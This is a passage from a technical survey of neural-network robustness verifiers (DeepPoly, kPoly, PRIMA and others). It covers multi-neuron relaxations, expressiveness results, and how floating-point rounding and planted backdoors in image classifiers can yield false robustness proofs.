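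The gain on real networks is substantial but slow to compute. On the 9×200 MNIST network at ε = 0.015, DeepZ proved 12% of the properties in 3.7 seconds each, DeepPoly 30% in 0.9 seconds, and RefineZono 38% in 826 seconds. RefineZono proved more than DeepPoly on 6 of 10 networks and the same share on the other 4. On one of those 4, a CIFAR-10 network, RefineZono took 765 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 0.6 seconds.

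The RefineZono tests also suggest why DeepPoly's result on MNIST ConvSmall fell from 70% to 13% in Singh's later slides. The same 13% appears in those tests for a network described as undefended, so the drop probably comes from a missing defence rather than from retraining with the same method.

For small networks, RefineZono is complete. It runs DeepZ once and, if the proof fails, uses the resulting ranges in a MILP for the entire network. On an MNIST network with 160 neurons, this took 28 seconds per image on average. The same MILP took 35 seconds with ranges from LPs and 123 seconds with ranges from interval analysis. DeepZ's ranges were the best compromise because LPs are slow to solve and interval analysis leaves too many ReLUs undecided.

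RefineZono's LPs still use the triangle relaxation, and its MILPs become too slow in deep layers. To get tighter bounds in reasonable time, a verifier has to change the relaxation.

### Bounding groups of neurons: kPoly

Later in 2019, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues from the same group, introduced k-ReLU, a relaxation that encloses k ReLUs jointly. Their verifier, kPoly, combines it with DeepPoly. The paper's illustration starts with the same first layer as the running example, which makes the effect of the joint relaxation easy to see.

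Since max(0, x) is half of x + |x|, the quantity 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 equals |x3| + |x4|. The inputs satisfy x3 + x4 ≤ 2, x3 − x4 ≤ 2 and the two conditions with the signs reversed, which together say that |x3| + |x4| is at most 2. Hence

2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

This single inequality involves both ReLUs, and no combination of triangles implies it. It implies both chords, because 2·x6 − x4 and 2·x5 − x3 are never negative. Substituting x3 + x4 = 2·x1 gives x5 + x6 ≤ 1 + x1, which is at most 2, the true maximum of x7. The upper bound on x11 − x12 falls from 4 to 3, which is also exact. In Singh and colleagues' own network, the next neuron computes x5 + 2·x6. DeepPoly and the triangle both give an upper bound of 5 for it, while the joint relaxation gives 4, the true maximum.

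In general, kPoly handles a ReLU layer as follows:

1. It divides the unstable neurons into groups of k, putting neurons with large triangles together.
2. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. That gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, 8 for a pair and 26 for a triple, and they cut corners off the box of input ranges.
3. It intersects this region with each of the 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Within each piece the ReLUs are affine.
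4. It computes the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and adds the hull's inequalities to an LP for the whole network.
5. It uses the LP to tighten the ranges of later neurons, or to try the proof again when DeepPoly alone has failed.

Computing the convex hull for a group of k neurons can take time exponential in k, so kPoly computes it directly only for pairs and triples. For groups of five, it combines the hulls of all ten triples.

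On the 9×200 network, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box around the ten outputs as 4.5·10¹⁴ with single neurons, 5.1·10⁷ with pairs and 3.0·10⁵ with triples. The box has ten dimensions, so each output's interval was on average about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times narrower with triples than with single neurons.

They also compared verifiers on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, leaving out misclassified ones. Times are averages per image.

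| Network | Training | ε | Images | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | normal | 0.026 | 960 | 160 in 0.3 s | 312 in 310 s | 441 in 307 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | normal | 0.015 | 950 | 259 in 0.9 s | 316 in 860 s | 506 in 464 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | normal | 0.12 | 980 | 158 in 3 s | 179 in 707 s | 347 in 477 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 711 in 21 s | 648 in 285 s | 736 in 40 s |
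| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 421 in 43 s | 305 in 592 s | 459 in 346 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Wong and Kolter | 8/255 | 290 | 243 in 12 s | 243 in 27 s | 245 in 91 s |

On the 9×200 network, kPoly proved nearly twice as many images as DeepPoly, but it took about five days to process the 950 images, while DeepPoly took a quarter of an hour. Each additional image therefore took kPoly about half an hour, compared with four hours for RefineZono. On the residual network, whose training already favours loose bounds, the joint relaxation proved two more images out of 290.

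A smaller test, on the first 100 images for ConvSmall, isolates the effect of grouping neurons. kPoly with single neurons is equivalent to the triangle method of Salman and colleagues. It proved 20 properties in that setting, in 9 seconds each, and 35 with groups. Choosing the groups at random gave 34, so the choice of groups mattered much less than having groups at all.

### PRIMA and cheaper ways past the limit

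In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) replaced kPoly's exact convex hulls with faster approximations and extended the idea to any non-linear activation. In the best cases, they report proofs for 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. The larger gains for sigmoid and tanh make sense, since k-ReLU did not cover those functions. Hard problems still take minutes. Müller and colleagues describe verifying a realistic network for autonomous driving "within a few minutes".

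Relaxing fewer groups of neurons jointly reduces the computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that existing methods compute joint bounds for every activation neuron, solve MILPs, or need a prior split of the problem. It proposes using a heuristic to choose a small subset of neurons, computing joint bounds only for those, and using single-neuron bounds for the rest.

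*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) improves on the triangle relaxation without grouping neurons. The triangle relates a ReLU's output only to its weighted input, while the 2020 relaxation relates the output to all the neurons in the weighted sum. For example, take y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) with both inputs in [0, 1]. The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's chord gives y ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2), which allows y = 0.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. But y ≤ x2 also holds, because x1 is at most 1, and it gives the exact value 0 at that point. The triangle doesn't imply this inequality, even though it involves only one ReLU. In tests on networks from ERAN, a fast propagation algorithm built on such inequalities proved more than the strongest possible method limited to the triangle.

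Semidefinite programming, which generalizes linear programming to matrices, can also capture interactions between neurons. The ReLU y = max(0, x) satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y·(y − x) = 0, and a semidefinite program can relax the products in these conditions for a whole layer at once. However, Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation is tighter when a layer has only one neuron. According to *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026), semidefinite relaxations give tighter bounds than linear programming but take more computation, which grows with the number of classes because each wrong label needs its own program.

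### Which functions a network can express for exact analysis

All these measurements concern particular networks, and training can change the network. That raises the question of whether some ReLU network always exists that computes a given function and that a relaxation analyses exactly on every box of inputs. Baader and colleagues, whose result on DeepPoly and convex functions came up earlier, study this for all the common relaxations. The table combines their results with older ones for continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable:

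| Relaxation | Increasing or decreasing functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, with a fixed slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Joint relaxation of a layer | yes | yes | yes |

DeepPoly and the triangle can both give exact answers here, but the triangle does so for more networks. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 bends, and a one-layer network can produce each bend with a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, correcting with a linear term. That gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks for the same function. The triangle analyses all of them exactly, while DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact only if the ReLUs open away from the minimum. DeepPoly therefore fails on the counterexample at the start of this section, which computes half of |x| as max(0, x) − 0.5·x, although slope 0 is exact on the earlier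 two-ReLU form of |x|.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation is inexact even for the maximum of x and y. The natural network is y + max(0, x − y). For inputs in [0, 1], the chord bounds the ReLU above by 0.5·(x − y) + 0.5, so the output's upper bound is 0.5·x + 0.5·y + 0.5. This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every finite ReLU network that computes this function. Their proof considers a neighbourhood of a point where x = y, small enough that every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on the line x = y. They show that such a network can be reduced to a single ReLU plus a linear term without loosening the triangle analysis, and that the only network of this form that computes the maximum is the one above.

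The result is surprising because the maximum never decreases as either input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range. The result does not rule out close approximations. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded closed region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network for which plain interval analysis is accurate to within that tolerance. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training would find such a network.

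Joint relaxations have a limit too, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved. They consider the strongest conceivable layer-by-layer method, which takes the exact convex hull of an entire layer's inputs and outputs. Their example has x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and a first layer

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

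The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. With x1 = −1, the first layer outputs (2, 0) at x2 = −1 and (0, 2) at x2 = 1. It never outputs their midpoint, (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both are positive. But any convex shape that contains all the first layer's outputs also contains (1, 1), and a method that proceeds layer by layer cannot exclude that point later. The sum is 0 at (1, 1), while its true minimum is 1. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant, so the error has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and to sigmoid and tanh.

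For every continuous piecewise linear function, including the maximum, there is a ReLU network that a layer-by-layer joint relaxation analyses exactly, which is not true of the triangle relaxation. Adding a polynomial number of ReLUs can convert a network to this form without changing the function it computes. Splitting the input region into convex pieces also restores exactness, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

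In their example, splitting the input once, at x2 = 0, raises the lower bound from 0 to 2/3. For x2 ≥ 0, the hull of the first layer's outputs has corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), which excludes (1, 1). By symmetry, the other half gives the same bound. Splitting further along the lines where the ReLUs switch makes every ReLU stable within its piece, and the bound becomes exact.

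## How far the guarantee holds: proofs, implementations and rounding errors

The soundness proofs for the ETH verifiers' rules, such as the proof of DeepPoly's ReLU rule, treat all quantities as real numbers. Computers run both the verifier and the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation to about 16 significant decimal digits in double precision (64 bits) or about 7 in single precision (32 bits). Because of this rounding, a rule that is sound for real numbers can return a shape that leaves out a value the network produces.

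### How rounding breaks a sound rule

Suppose a verifier keeps only three decimal places. For a ReLU with input range [−1, 5], the chord is 5/6·x + 5/6, which rounds to 0.833·x + 0.833. At x = 5 the rounded line reaches only 4.998, but the ReLU outputs 5. The verifier could then certify the false claim that the output never exceeds 4.999. In double precision the error is far smaller, but it has the same effect.

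Regrouping a sum can also change its result, because floating-point addition is not associative. Above 2⁵³, double precision can store only even whole numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is therefore 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Verifiers routinely regroup sums, for instance when back-substitution collects terms.

### Intervals in place of numbers

DeepZ and DeepPoly both respond by replacing each coefficient with an interval that contains its exact value. In DeepZ, a neuron's expression becomes

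x̂ = [α0, β0] + [α1, β1]·ε1 + … + [αp, βp]·εp.

After each operation, the verifier rounds the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up. The ReLU rule treats its slope λ and half-height μ the same way. In the three-digit example, DeepPoly's chord becomes [0.833, 0.834]·x + [0.833, 0.834]. Its upper end at x = 5 is 5.004, which is above 5.

Outward rounding covers the exact result of each operation, but the network may round differently or add its terms in another order. Singh and colleagues therefore add error terms from a 2004 method by Antoine Miné for analysing ordinary programs. When two intervals a and b are added, the result widens by

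2⁻ᵖ·(max |a| + max |b|) + m

on each side. Here max |a| is the largest absolute value in a, p is 52 for double precision and 23 for single, and m is the smallest positive number the format can store. For 2⁵³ + 1, outward rounding gives [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and the error terms add at least 2 on each side. After the verifier subtracts 2⁵³, which adds further error terms, the interval extends at least from −6 to 8. It contains both 0 and 1, the results of the two orders.

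DeepPoly's back-substitution picks a neuron's lower or upper linear bound by the sign of its coefficient, so interval coefficients create a new problem. If two terms should cancel exactly, rounding may leave an interval such as [−0.001, 0.002], which has no definite sign. DeepPoly then uses the neuron's numeric range instead of its linear bounds. If the neuron lies in [−1, 3], the smallest possible product is −0.001 · 3 = −0.003, so a lower bound replaces the whole term with −0.003. This loses the neuron's relation to earlier neurons, but the loss is small because the coefficient is close to 0.

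Sigmoid and tanh need another exception because, over a narrow range, the curve almost coincides with its chord. For a range 10⁻⁷ wide, the sigmoid and its chord are at most about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, roughly the spacing between neighbouring double-precision numbers. Rounding the slope can then push an upper chord below the curve before the end of the range. According to Singh and colleagues, this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects this and returns the box [g(l), g(u)], rounded outwards. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so its box is at most a quarter as high as the input range is wide.

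### Where the ETH tools stop accounting for rounding

The DeepZ and DeepPoly papers both describe Fast-Lin as unsound in floating point, and the DeepPoly paper calls adapting it to be sound "non-trivial". The DeepPoly paper also lists Reluplex, a complete method, as unsound in floating point, so complete methods can return false proofs too.

ETH Zurich describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solver used by RefineZono, RefinePoly and ERAN's complete verification. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with joint relaxations. The additional proofs found with this solver therefore carry a weaker guarantee than those of DeepZ or DeepPoly alone.

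Accounting for rounding also limits which hardware some tools can use. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, includes its own version of DeepPoly. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that the tool encloses each exact result between two floating-point numbers. This sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed.

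### False proofs on a trained network

An error in the sixteenth digit seems unlikely to change an image's label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which it does. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes a network as a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and attacked each in three steps:

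1. They took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. Darkening it by a further factor of less than 10⁻⁷ made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the image in the L∞ ball where the correct label's lead over the others was smallest. That lead was close to 0.
3. They changed small patches of this image at random, by at most 2·10⁻⁷ per pixel, and kept each change that reduced the lead. The search never left the ball.

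At that scale, rounding makes the network's output fluctuate, and the search exploits the fluctuations to change the label. Jia and Rinard ran it on 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing a convolution, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. The search succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 cases for each of the other four methods.

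The darkened images were chosen because they sit at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of the error rate on ordinary test images. The result still shows that false proofs exist for networks that nobody tampered with.

Incomplete verifiers are harder to exploit in this way because their bounds are usually looser than the exact bounds by much more than a rounding error. On the MNIST network, CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify reported proofs for all 64 images.

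That slack disappears if the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with two output scores. The first is a ReLU neuron u whose bias they set as high as possible while keeping u inactive for every input in the region. The second is the constant 10⁻⁷. In real arithmetic u is always 0, so the second label always wins, and CROWN proved this. Yet for each of the five implementations, they found inputs on which rounding made u larger than 10⁻⁷. To speed up its analysis, the verifier merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into one set of weights, which gives different rounding errors from computing layer by layer. An attacker could hide the small margin by multiplying the scores by 10⁷ at the end.

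Jia and Rinard did not attack DeepZ or DeepPoly. They note that both account for rounding when the network computes its layers as direct dot products, so the analysis would have to be extended to cover Winograd convolutions. Their attack on the solver matters more for ERAN's refinement modes, which also use Gurobi.

Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to cover rounding errors, such as verifying ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough. They consider a solver with outward rounding more feasible than exact arithmetic, which would also require the network itself to run exactly. Another option is to restrict activations to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁. If s₀·s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of s₀·s₁ removes the error.

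### Verified in one setting, run in another

Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the exact result, but not that they contain the result a particular computer calculates. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the first property theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness, and prove that the first does not imply the second.

Their simplest counterexample adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³. If a verifier adds the ones first, every step is exact and interval arithmetic returns an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. A deployed network that starts from 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and ends at 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's interval.

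DeepZ's error terms are wide enough to cover this case, but not a sum with nine ones. The verifier first adds the ones to get about 9 and then makes a single addition involving 2⁵³, so the error terms lower the result by only a few units. The deployed network can add the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time and lose 1 in each of the nine additions. It then returns 2⁵³, which is below the verifier's lower bound.

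Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the same order, precision and rounding as the network. But graphics processors split sums among parallel threads, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. No simple rule gives the worst order. Szász and colleagues show that adding numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the smallest possible sum, and they suspect that finding that sum is NP-hard.

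To test existing verifiers, they planted backdoors in an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. Each backdoor contains a detector neuron that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The result depends on how the computer does the addition, and under chosen conditions it triggers the backdoor, which changes the network's answers. Accuracy on unperturbed images then falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

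Three further detectors respond to the order of addition:

- Order1 mixes ones with large positive and negative terms. Its exact sum is 15, but adding from left to right gives 0.
- Order2 adds 512 small numbers that total 2, then adds and subtracts 2²⁴ or 2⁵³, depending on the precision. If the large number comes early, the small ones vanish and the sum is 0.
- Order3 does the same with 512 ones, so its exact sum is 512.

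Changing the batch size alone can change the order of operations. In PyTorch on a GPU, the network with the Order1 backdoor had 0.11% accuracy when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. Order2 changed the answers in one of the eight settings tested, and Order3 in none. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch Order3, because it is hard to list every order that a complex system might use.

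They then ran each verifier on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier catches a backdoor if it does not prove any of these images robust. The last row of the table uses an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits rounding inside the verifier's solver instead of differences between computers.

| Backdoor | DeepZ and DeepPoly | RefinePoly | β-CROWN, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different precision | missed | missed | missed |
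| Order1 | caught | caught | caught |
| Order2 | caught | caught | missed |
| Order3 | missed | missed | missed |
| Solver rounding | caught | missed | caught |

RefineZono gave the same results as DeepZ on the first four backdoors and stopped with a Gurobi error on the last. The last row supports ETH Zurich's own statement about ERAN, because DeepZ and DeepPoly withstood the solver attack and RefinePoly did not.

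DeepZ and DeepPoly probably caught Order2 because of their error terms. Widening by a few units is enough to reach from 2 down to 0, but not from 512. Szász and colleagues call such successes lucky accidents, since no theorem guarantees them.

The precision backdoor looks easier to fix. The verifiers ran in 64-bit arithmetic, and the backdoor reacted to 32-bit arithmetic. Miné's formula lets a verifier compute in one precision and cover the rounding errors of another. With p = 23, the error term for 2²⁴ is 2, which would be enough to include the 32-bit result. The user would have to tell the verifier which precision the deployed network uses.

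These backdoors require an attacker who can choose the weights, which is a realistic threat when someone verifies a network from an untrusted source. They show that not all of DeepPoly's proofs hold on every computer, but they don't show that it has returned a false proof for an ordinary trained network. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect one to need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, such as a fixed order of operations, and mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative with bounded rounding errors.

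### Checking the rules by machine

A proof on paper can contain mistakes even when it assumes real arithmetic. The DeepZ and DeepPoly papers both contain small mistakes in their treatment of sigmoid. These are harmless once corrected, but a similar mistake in a new rule could make that rule unsound.

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for writing such rules in a form that a program can check. Its lead author is Avaljot Singh, and Gagandeep Singh, the first author of the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers, is a coauthor. A verifier that takes thousands of lines of code in existing libraries takes tens of lines in ConstraintFlow, and the automatic soundness check takes a few minutes.

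A specification gives the bounds stored for each neuron, the abstract transformer for each operation, and the order in which to visit the neurons. The DeepPoly specification fits in 20 lines. The published specification differs slightly from the 2019 method in that it always uses 0 as the lower bound of an unstable ReLU, instead of choosing between two slopes, and includes the numeric bounds in the concretization.

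An SMT solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. To check the ReLU rule, it searches for a counterexample, meaning numbers l < 0 < u and an input x in [l, u] for which max(0, x) lies outside the rule's bounds. If there is no counterexample, the rule is sound. If the upper bound were mistakenly written as u·x/(u − l), without the chord's constant term, the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the bound is 0.5.

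The affine rule is harder, because a neuron can have any number of inputs and back-substitution can pass through any number of layers. Writing out every possible connection would overwhelm the solver, since a network with 10,000 neurons has up to 10⁸ of them. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) solves this with ProveSound, a checking procedure for ConstraintFlow. ProveSound checks each rule on a "symbolic DNN", a small network with unknown values that stands for every part of a real network to which the rule could apply. For back-substitution, the specification includes the condition that the current expression never exceeds the neuron it bounds from below. A proof that one substitution preserves this condition covers any number of substitutions. The 2019 paper uses the same argument.

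According to Singh and colleagues, ProveSound can prove rules correct or find bugs in them, for both existing verifiers and new abstract domains. They report the first automatic soundness proofs for networks with any number of layers and millions of learned parameters per layer. However, the procedure is bounded, and the 2024 paper likewise describes its guarantee as covering "arbitrary (but bounded)" architectures.

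ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the code that implements them. ERAN and ELINA, the library beneath it, are large programs that use techniques such as pointer arithmetic, and Singh and colleagues explain that general program verifiers are unsuited to checking them. The DeepPoly specification uses real numbers for its bounds, so the check also omits the interval coefficients, outward rounding and error terms. A mistake in any of these could still produce a false proof.
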